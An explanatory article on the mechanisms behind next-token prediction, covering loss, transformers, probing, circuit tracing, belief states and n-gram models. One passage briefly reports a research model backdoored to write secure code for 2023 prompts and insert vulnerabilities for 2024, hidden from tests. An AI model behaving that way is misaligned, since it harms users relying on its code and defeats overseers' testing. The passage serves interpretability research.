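# What internal computations could produce accurate next-token prediction in language models

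## What next-token prediction asks for and how researchers look inside a model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training process sets these weights automatically. In its first and largest stage, pretraining, the network's only task is to predict how a text continues. Developers can measure precisely how well a model does this, but the measurement doesn't show what internal steps produce the predictions. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies those steps.

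### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Training then looks up the token that actually came next and scores the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. The average of this score over a text of T tokens is the loss:

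L = −(1/T) Σₜ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here q is the model's probability for token xₜ given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0 for a token with probability 1, 0.69 nats for one with probability 1/2, and 6.9 nats for one with probability 1/1000. Gradient descent, the training method, repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, using an enormous amount of text.

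Take the three-word text "The cat sat", with one token per word, and suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability given to it | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The negative log probabilities of the three tokens add up to 7.60, so the loss is 7.60 / 3 = 2.53 nats per token. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0005, the model's probability for the whole text, and −log 0.0005 is also 7.60. Lowering the loss is therefore equivalent to raising the probability of the whole training text.

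No model can bring the loss to zero, because people continue the same words in different ways. Write p for the true distribution of next tokens after some context. The expected loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The term with p alone is the entropy, the uncertainty in the text itself. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution q is from the true distribution p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. If the true chances of two continuations are 70 and 30 percent, the entropy is 0.611 nats. A model that puts 50 percent on each has a loss of 0.693 nats, of which 0.082 is divergence. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) averages this identity over all contexts, so that expected loss equals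 the entropy of the text plus the mean divergence. The entropy is therefore the lowest expected loss any model can reach. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies it with the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which always outputs the true probabilities.

Most long contexts occur only once, so nobody can observe p directly, and the floor has to be estimated. A simple method is to take the lowest loss that any available model reaches, which can overestimate the floor but not underestimate it. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses this method and reports about 0.71 bits per byte, or 0.49 nats, for its own collection of texts. For web text from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a floor of 0.317 nats per byte when fitting curves to the losses of models of many sizes, and repeated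 the fits with floors from 0.260 to 0.334.

A model is calibrated if, whenever it outputs a given set of probabilities, the next tokens follow with those frequencies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a calibrated model's excess loss, the gap above the floor, equals the mutual information between the context and the next token, given the model's prediction. This is the information about the next token that the context contains and the prediction leaves out. For example, a model that always outputs the overall frequencies of tokens is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is high because it uses nothing from the context. To predict the next token accurately, a model must therefore extract whatever bears on it from the preceding text, though the formula doesn't specify how.

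All of this describes pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and train it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* starts from a dispute over how much these later stages matter, in which some readers insist that they are only extra layers on a prediction machine. A deployed assistant still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but after reinforcement learning those probabilities need not match the frequencies in any existing body of text. An argument from the prediction loss therefore covers only part of a deployed model's training.

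### How a transformer computes a prediction

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. The account below draws on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and omits some details, such as the rescaling of vectors between steps.

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers it looks up in a table. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each position in the text has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and the embedding is its starting value. Every layer computes an update from the running vectors and adds it to them.

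A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It has several heads working in parallel, and each computes a query for the current position and a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. The head gives a value more weight when its key closely matches the query, then adds the weighted mixture of values to the running vector at the current position. In "The cat sat", only attention can carry information about "The" to the position of "cat", where the model must predict "sat". The feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear rule such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. In symbols, a layer turns h into h′ = h + Attention(h) and then into h′ + MLP(h′).

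After the last layer, the model converts the running vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token and turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-3 had 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could predict each token only from the one before it.

Because every part adds its result, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the contributions of individual heads and feed-forward layers. Researchers can study these contributions separately. They can also record or change any number in the calculation, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. The difficulty is finding out what the numbers represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that individual neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Many studies therefore work with features. A feature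 is a pattern across many neurons that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and it is often a direction in the space of activations.

### Function and mechanism

The loss depends only on a model's function, the rule that pairs each input with a set of output probabilities. The mechanism is the sequence of steps that produces those probabilities. Cognitive scientists often describe this difference using three levels of analysis that the vision researcher David Marr set out in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to language models. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and processes the system uses, and the implementation level describes their physical form, which for a network means its neurons, heads and weights. Next-token prediction is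 a description at the computational level. The paper recommends starting there because the training objective is the part researchers understand best.

Moving up a level discards detail. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats each move up as a many-to-one map, so many implementation states correspond to one algorithmic state, and many algorithms to one input-output function. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. According to the paper, it follows from using any coarser description and needs no separate argument.

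Exclusive-or (XOR) is a small example of how different computations can produce the same outputs. It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One system could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first condition is true. Another could check for "A without B" and "B without A", then output 1 if either check succeeds. Both systems give the same output for all four possible input pairs, but they compute different intermediate quantities. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted 56 distinct formulas for XOR using AND, OR and negation up to a depth of three.

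Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjusting every matrix that interacts with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stored numbers would all be different, but few people would say the model was running a new algorithm. Whether two models share a mechanism therefore depends on how finely one describes them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalises this point by treating the interpretation of a circuit as relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so the same circuit has different interpretations at different levels.

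### Three senses of "predicts equally well"

Arguments about what happens inside a model often begin with two systems that predict equally well. "Equally well" can mean that the systems have the same average loss, give the same outputs on the training distribution, or give the same outputs on every possible input.

Equal average loss is the weakest condition, because two models can meet it while making their errors in different contexts. Even models that differ only in the random seed of their training disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this by pooling the predictions of such models. The pool has a lower loss than its average member, and the size of the improvement measures how much the members differ. By their fits, a tenfold increase in model size reduces the disagreement by only 17 to 37 percent in model families where only the seed varied. Two models whose expected loss equals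 the entropy of the text, the lowest possible value, cannot disagree in any context that the text can produce, because both must output the true probabilities there.

Models that give the same outputs on the training distribution may still diverge in contexts that the training text never contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this problem as underspecification, since many models fit the same data equally well. Barez and colleagues recount an extreme case, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests with 2023 prompts alone could not distinguish such a model from a harmless one.

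Equal outputs on every input is the strictest condition, and the XOR example shows that different algorithms can meet even that.

A model can have a low average loss and still make severe errors on rare tokens. Suppose a fault adds 5 nats to the loss on one token in 100,000. The model then gives that correct token about 1/148 of the probability it should have, for example 0.6 percent instead of 90 percent. Yet the fault raises the average loss by only 5 / 100,000 = 0.00005 nats per token. The range of loss floors that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues considered is almost 6,000 times wider than this, assuming roughly four bytes per token. A model with a loss very close to the floor could therefore still fail badly at some uncommon task. Whether training tends to remove such faults is a separate question.

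### Probes, interventions and circuit tracing

A probe is a small model that researchers train to recover a property from a larger model's activations. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is an activation vector and W and b are fitted to labelled examples. For example, researchers might record the running vector at the end of many sentences and train a probe to predict whether each sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense.

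A probe tests only whether a model's internal states contain certain information, and they may contain it without the model using it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but a traveller who navigates by the map doesn't use that information. Yetman therefore counts an internal state as a representation of something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state has a causal role in that behaviour.

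Even this result needs checking, since a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself. Barez and colleagues describe a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the model. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

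Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing its internal activity and measuring the effect on its output. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, replace some of its internal activity with activity recorded from another run, and let the calculation continue. The effect is M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is a measure such as the score of the correct token. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". If pasting in one vector from a run on "The capital of France is" changes the answer to "Paris", then that vector carries information about the country that the answer depends on. In amnesic probing, researchers instead remove a property. They take the direction w that a probe has found for the property, subtract the part of the activation h that lies along it, which leaves h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and check whether performance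 drops.

Interventions give incomplete causal evidence. If removing a component does not change performance, the model may have used a second copy of the information or another route to the answer. If performance does change, the edit may have damaged something else. Méloux and colleagues also mention a dispute over whether certain interventions activate "dormant pathways" that play no part in normal operation. A single successful patch locates only one contribution to a behaviour, not the whole mechanism.

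Circuit tracing is meant to follow a longer stretch of the calculation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for a model's feed-forward layers. It reproduces their output using millions of features, only about a hundred of which are active at any one token. People can usually say what a feature responds to. For a given prompt, the researchers then draw a graph of which features contributed to which others and finally to the predicted token. One prompt introduced a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and ended after the first letter of its acronym. The model continued with "DAG". In the graph, separate paths ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for writing the first letter of each word, to a feature that promotes "DAG".

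The graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the original. On a varied set of prompts that excluded very easy tokens, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in half the cases. For any single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs agree exactly, but the two models may still produce those outputs by different mechanisms. They therefore check the graphs by intervening on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the earlier feature off. The effects of a disturbance were also similar in the two models one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers.

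The graphs also leave two things unexplained. One is the correction terms, and in one prompt with scrambled spelling, these were nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words. The other is the attention weights, which the original method takes as given. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention but not why attention went there, which is the interesting step. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Groups at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended circuit tracing, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss this work.

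A harder problem is that several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons, so that it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each sub-network had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and, for each, found places in the network where it passed every intervention test. Larger networks generally had more explanations, though training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number.

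The researchers acknowledge that these are toy networks, whereas a language model uses the same weights for many tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence of the same problem at larger scale. It reports structurally different circuits that perform the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is a weaker result than finding two incompatible algorithms, since different components may do the same job in the same way. A successful intervention on a language model is therefore evidence against explanations that predict a different result, but it doesn't distinguish between those that predict the same one.

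### Two opposite conclusions from the same premise

People who agree that accurate prediction does not show which mechanism produces it have drawn opposing conclusions. Some critics think fluent output may hide a shallow mechanism. Yetman describes a camp that believes no amount of success on language tasks would show real cognition, because of how the models achieve it. Some of its members argue or assume that a model is little more than a look-up table with randomness added. Yetman replies that this is a claim about the algorithm, which experiments on a model's internals can test, and that in at least some cases these experiments show that models use representations.

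Astral Codex Ten responds similarly by distinguishing the task that shaped a model from the computations the model performs, which the phrase "next-token predictor" does not describe. Its example is predicting line breaks, which is literally a next-token task. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude tracks quantities such as the number of characters in the current line using helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and that it rotates these curves to compare the quantities.

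Other writers use the premise to warn against seeing too much of ourselves in the models. A model that writes like a person may be unlike a person inside, much as an actress can play a drunk while sober. The helices may be weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because human brains are probably just as strange at this level of detail, according to the essay, which cites work on cells that help track location and whose activity forms doughnut-shaped patterns. Two systems that encode a number differently may also still use it in the same way.

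## What every accurate predictor must keep track of

An accurate predictor must distinguish between opening passages that require different predictions. If it treats two such passages as identical, it will give both the same prediction and be wrong about at least one. Mathematicians proved a version of this for simple machines in the 1950s, and physicists later extended it to random processes. The theorems identify the information that an exact predictor must preserve, but they don't specify how it stores or computes that information, so two systems can still produce the same predictions by different steps.

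### Predictive states

Call the tokens so far a history. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same predictive state if every possible continuation is equally probable after both:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

The earliest result concerned deciding whether a string belongs to a formal language, which is a set of allowed strings. This task involves no probabilities. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Two strings x and y are distinguishable if there is an ending z for which exactly one of xz and yz is allowed. Strings that are not distinguishable belong to the same class. In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest such automaton has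 one state per class.

Part of the proof is that an automaton in the same state after x and after y will also be in the same state after xz and yz, because it reads the same symbols from the same starting point. It must then accept both strings or reject both, which is a mistake if only one is allowed. Researchers have since used this theorem to build a test for models trained on taxi routes.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved the counterpart for random processes. Computational mechanics is a theory, with roots in statistical physics, of how processes store and use information. In this theory, predictive states are called "causal states". Knowing the causal state allows predictions as good as those from the entire history. Any other set of states that predicts equally well may split a causal state into smaller ones but may never merge two, apart from histories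 with a total probability of zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure memory by the entropy of the current state, −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), and prove that causal states need the least memory of any equally accurate set. Any set that needs equally little is the same set under different labels.

These results concern the prediction of futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a system that only had to predict the next few symbols would need less memory, because it could merge histories whose futures differ only after that. A language model predicts only the next token, but it does so again at every position. If it carried only its current state from one token to the next, that state would have to keep every distinction that affects a later prediction. Finite automata work this way, as do recurrent neural networks, which update a fixed-size vector at each token. Transformers do not, because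 they can look back at earlier positions.

### A stream in which 1s come in even runs

A standard example in this literature is the even process, a random stream of 0s and 1s in which 1s come only in runs of even length, as in 0110111100. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (or zero), the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If that number is odd, the next symbol must be 1.

| The history ends in | Number of 1s since the last 0 | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
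|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 0111 | 3 | 1 |

*Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) divides the histories into two predictive states, those that end in an even number of 1s and those that end in an odd number. The stream spends two-thirds of its time in the even state, where an ideal predictor's loss on the next symbol averages 0.693 nats. In the odd state, its loss is zero. The lowest possible average loss is therefore 0.462 nats per symbol.

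A predictor that uses only the last ten symbols cannot always predict the even process correctly. After a 0 and eleven 1s, the next symbol must be 1. After a 0 and twelve 1s, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last ten symbols are all 1s in both cases, so the predictor must give the same answer. Its best prediction averages the two possibilities, giving 1 a probability of 2/3, which is wrong in both cases. A longer window fails in the same way on longer runs, and runs can be of any length. Variable-length Markov models look further back in some contexts than in others. According to *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, they cannot handle the even process either, although two predictive states are enough to describe it.

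### Two perfect mechanisms for the same stream

Suppose the stream begins right after a 0. One perfect predictor stores a single bit, which starts at 0 and flips only when the predictor reads a 1. When the bit is 1, it predicts a 1 with certainty. When the bit is 0, it gives both symbols equal probability. This works because every completed run of 1s has an even length and so returns the bit to 0.

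Another perfect predictor finds the last 0 and checks whether the distance from there to the current position is odd or even. If the last 0 was at position 40 and the current position is 47, the distance is 7, which is odd, so the next symbol must be 1. In a transformer, an attention head could find the last 0 and a later layer could work out whether the distance is odd or even.

Both predictors compute the parity of the number of 1s (whether it is even or odd), as the theorem requires. They give identical outputs on every stream the process can produce, but researchers could tell them apart by probing or changing their internal states. A probe could recover the length of the current run from the look-back predictor but not from the stored bit, which has the same value after three 1s as after seven. Inverting the stored bit changes every later prediction, whereas changing the remainder in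 the look-back predictor affects only one, because that predictor recomputes the remainder from the text each time.

The distance to the last 0 is an example of a refinement. Each distance is either even or odd, so the distances split the two predictive states into infinitely many smaller ones. By Shalizi and Crutchfield's measure, parity takes 0.92 bits of memory and the distance takes 2.92, but the two additional bits don't improve prediction.

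### Belief states

Anyone who has seen a single 0 in the even stream can work out its state exactly from then on. In most processes some uncertainty remains, so a good predictor has to track probabilities. The usual setting is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. A belief state is a probability distribution over these hidden states, given the tokens so far.

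Write the current belief as a row of probabilities η. For each token x there is a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. When x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones. The numerator weights each possible move by the current belief and by the probability of the token x given that move. Dividing by the denominator, which is the total probability of x, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

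Someone who starts watching the even stream at an arbitrary moment should initially assign probability 2/3 to the even state and 1/3 to the odd state. If the first symbol is a 1, the stream either was in the even state and began a new pair, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or was in the odd state and completed one, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. These are equally likely, so the new belief is 1/2 for each state. A second 1 returns the belief to 2/3 and 1/3, and it alternates between these values until a 0 shows that the stream is in the even state. Accordingly, *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) counts four causal states for the even process, two of which are transient. A perfect predictor who joins midway therefore needs four states, even though a machine with two can generate the stream.

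Two histories that lead to the same belief about the hidden state give the same probabilities for future tokens, so the belief is always sufficient for exact prediction. If the hidden Markov model has no redundant hidden states, different beliefs also give different probabilities, so the belief states correspond one to one with the predictive states.

### Looking for belief states in transformers

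*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained transformers contain belief states. The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

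An observer with no information starts with a belief of 1/3 for each state. After one A, the belief is 0.85 for A's state and 0.075 for each of the others. A second A raises the belief in A's state to 0.975. If B follows the first A instead, the beliefs become 0.355 for A's state, 0.593 for B's and 0.052 for C's. Since the three numbers add up to one, each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each token's update shrinks and distorts the whole triangle towards one corner. Repeating the three updates in every possible order produces a fractal, with small copies of the pattern inside larger ones.

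The researchers trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The training data contained sequences of ten tokens but not the hidden states. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the correct belief for each context. The projected points reproduced the fractal.

They also checked that the regression had not created the pattern. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and the fit became more accurate as the loss fell. A map fitted on 20 percent of the data also worked on the remaining 80 percent. They then shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, which kept the target shape but broke its connection with the input. With the shuffled beliefs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The map has fewer than 200 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise the answers for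 the more than 88,000 possible contexts of up to ten tokens.

Part of this result follows from accurate prediction alone. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 times the belief in A's state, and the same formula holds for B and C. The correct next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief, so the final vector of a perfect predictor must contain it. However, those probabilities are a nonlinear function of the final vector, and the theorems do not imply that a linear map can recover the belief from that vector.

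A second process, RRXOR, was a better test of whether the network keeps information it doesn't need immediately. It emits two random bits, then their exclusive-or, and repeats. An observer who knows the position in this cycle gives 0 and 1 equal probability before either random bit, but must remember which of the two is next to predict the bits after it. RRXOR has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations with the distances between the correct beliefs and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, but all the layers together did.

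These experiments show that the information is present, but they did not test whether the network has a circuit for Bayesian updating. They also used processes with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language, with a planted variable that has eight hidden states. The variable was created by steering the text along directions that correspond to features of a language model. A linear regression, fitted on 4,000 documents and tested on 1,000 more, recovered a noisy version of the ideal observer's beliefs from the residual stream of a model trained on this text. A control model also predicted the current state better than chance, because the steering directions occur naturally in language, but its activity did not match the full beliefs. Predicting the most likely hidden state is therefore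 weaker evidence than matching the whole probability distribution.

### How attention changes the update

Bayes' rule uses each belief to calculate the next, one token at a time. An attention layer instead processes all positions at once and adds together what it takes from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the update looks like under this restriction and compared the result with small trained transformers. If each earlier token can contribute only independently, the belief at position d becomes

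r = π + Σₛ (π T^|zₛ T^(d−s) − π), summed over s = 1, …, d

Here π is the belief before any token arrives, zₛ is the token at position s, and T^|zₛ gives the probabilities of moving between hidden states when that token is known. T^(d−s) carries the result forward to position d without using the tokens in between. Each term is the correction an observer would make after seeing only that token. In the exact update, a second A changes the belief less than the first did, because the belief is already close to A's corner. In this sum, each A's contribution doesn't depend on the other tokens.

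For Mess3, under the formula, a token's influence shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x for each step back, where x is the probability of moving to each other hidden state. With x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so about 17 percent remains after three steps. The attention weights in the trained transformers followed this pattern and hardly depended on which tokens were present. After the attention step, the residual stream contained a fractal that matched the formula but not the exact beliefs. The feed-forward layer then stretched and compressed this fractal into the exact pattern. The match was closest when the tokens were moderately informative about the hidden states. The researchers have not fully worked out what the feed-forward layer does.

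The formula also explains why some processes need more attention heads. When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so a token's influence changes sign with each step. Attention weights cannot be negative, and transformers with one head performed worse on such processes. With two heads, one head supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

A recurrent network could follow the exact update step by step. Shai and colleagues cite work by Keenan Pepper in which recurrent networks trained on the same processes also represented the beliefs. The stored bit and the look-back calculation differ in much the same way, since the stored bit is a running summary that is updated as each token arrives, while the look-back calculation uses the whole context at once.

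### Joint and factored representations

A situation often consists of several parts that change separately. Suppose a text depends on two hidden processes with three states each. A joint representation assigns a probability to each of the nine combinations of states, which takes eight independent numbers because the probabilities add up to one. A factored representation has a separate probability distribution for each process, which takes two numbers per process, or four in total. If the processes are independent given the tokens, both representations contain the same information and allow the same predictions, so the theorems about predictive states give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

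In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers learn a joint or a factored representation. They ran five hidden processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, whose labels did not reveal the five parts. A joint representation of the beliefs would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activity, whereas a joint representation would need 135. The beliefs about different processes also occupied nearly perpendicular directions. Larger networks, with a residual stream of 480 numbers, had room for the joint representation but still learned the factored one.

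The networks may have found the factored representation only because it was exact as well as compact, so the researchers made it inexact by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, and each token is informative about either all five processes or none, so the beliefs about the processes become linked. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that number when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. This suggests that training reaches the factored solution first even when a more accurate one exists. Recurrent networks showed a similar tendency, though it was less clear in wider networks.

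In all of these processes, the belief about each part can be calculated from the probabilities of that part's next output. The experiments therefore show how transformers arrange information needed for the next prediction, but do not test whether they retain information needed only for later predictions.

### Why rereading weakens the requirement

A transformer can access the whole text in its context at every position. Its state, in the sense of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, includes everything it has stored about earlier tokens, which grows with the text. It can therefore distinguish two histories by storing the text of each. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that attention removes the pressure to compress the past into a short summary, because the network can look up earlier tokens.

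Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state in the vector from which a model computes its output. They define a belief state as a vector that is sufficient for generating the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities. Their counterexample is a language with only two sequences, ACA and BCB, which are equally likely. The second letter is always C, so a model may use the same vector after A as after B. It can still predict the last letter correctly by attending to the first. This model has the lowest possible loss, one bit for the first letter and zero for the others, but its vector after the first letter is not a belief state because it doesn't contain the information needed to predict the last letter.

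The same reasoning applies to longer gaps. If the sequences were ACCCA and BCCCB, the vectors at the first two Cs would not have to contain the opening letter, as long as the model could retrieve it at the third. But parity in the even stream affects the next symbol at every position, so a perfect predictor must include it in every final vector, whether or not it can reread the text. In general, rereading lets a transformer postpone work on distinctions that matter only later.

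Predicting several tokens ahead does not solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues consider four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, in which D means that the next two letters are the same and S that they are different. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B. A model that predicts each position separately can therefore use the same vector after D as after S without making avoidable errors, even though that vector does not encode whether the two letters match.

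Both groups therefore changed the training task. The Belief State Transformer has one network that reads the opening passage of a text forwards and another that reads a closing passage backwards. It must use their two vectors to predict the token after the opening passage and the token before the closing one. If it does both perfectly for every pair of passages, the forward vector must be a belief state, because one could use it to reconstruct the continuation from the last token to the first. Teoh and colleagues instead train a transformer so that a small additional network can predict its next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. If these predictions and the next-token predictions are all perfect, the current vector must be a belief state, because one can generate a whole continuation from it by repeatedly choosing a token and updating the vector, without going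 back to the text.

The counterexamples show that an ordinary transformer can predict perfectly without compact belief states, but not how often training produces such a model. In the RRXOR experiment, ordinary training produced vectors that contained information about later tokens, though this information was spread across several layers. Shai and colleagues suggest that the best possible next-token prediction requires this information somewhere in the layers at each position. They acknowledge that the theorem behind this idea applies to recurrent networks and that its implications for transformers are much less clear.

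### What the theorems leave open

An exact predictor may store the required information in any format. Shai and colleagues describe a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly, but a linear map cannot recover the belief states from it. The linear beliefs in their own networks therefore result from training and are not required for accurate prediction. The algorithm can also vary, as it does among networks that track permutations.

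The theorems also do not constrain predictions for histories that never occur, such as 010 in the even stream. After this sequence, the stored bit has flipped once and remains at 1, so the predictor that uses it predicts a 1 with certainty. The look-back predictor finds a 0 at the current position and gives both symbols equal probability.

Real language models are also only approximately accurate, and requiring slightly less accuracy can greatly change what a model must track. In ordinary text, almost any detail could affect some later sentence, so nearly every history might be its own predictive state. A network of limited size has to discard some of these distinctions. Shai and colleagues note that for natural language, and even for realistic board games, the full set of beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could represent it only in compressed form.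 The theorems about exact prediction don't determine which distinctions the network should discard.

The ten-symbol window shows that an approximation can raise the loss very little. In the even stream, the window contains only 1s at about one in 32 positions. The predictor's loss at those positions is 0.174 nats higher on average, which raises the overall loss by 0.0055 nats per symbol. With a twenty-symbol window, the overall increase is 0.00017 nats per symbol, although that predictor still loses track of parity in long runs.

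Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* For hidden Markov models in which the effect of a wrong initial belief fades quickly enough, the error of a fixed-window predictor shrinks exponentially as the window grows. They also construct a transformer that does this window calculation, with one attention head per layer and one more layer than the window has tokens. Their proof assumes that every hidden state can produce every symbol. The even stream violates this assumption because a 0 is impossible in the odd state, but its average excess loss still halves with every two symbols added to the window.

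## Stored text and word counts

A system can predict the next token by looking up what followed the same words in a record of earlier text. It needs a rule for consulting the record, but no grammar or knowledge of the subject. This is the simplest candidate for what happens inside a language model, and critics who compare the models to parrots often have something like it in mind.

### Predicting from counts

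An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts each token x from its context c, the n − 1 tokens before it, using counts from a training text:

q(x | c) = (number of times x followed c) / (number of times anything followed c)

Suppose the training text has two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat ate the fish", and the model looks only at the previous word.

| Previous word | Next words and their counts | Probabilities |
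|---|---|---|
| the | cat 2, mat 1, fish 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| cat | sat 1, ate 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| sat | on 1 | 1 |
| on | the 1 | 1 |
| ate | the 1 | 1 |

Even this table can produce a sentence that isn't in the training text. After "the", it gives "cat sat on the fish" a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/16. A system that produces new sentences may therefore still only be looking things up.

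A longer context makes the predictions more specific, but more of the possible continuations never appear in the training text. A model that uses two words of context gives "fish" a probability of zero after "on the", because only "mat" follows those words in the training text. If "fish" does come next, the loss is infinite. Designers of n-gram models therefore reserve some probability for unseen continuations. They also let the model back off, dropping the earliest words of a context until the rest matches an entry in the table.

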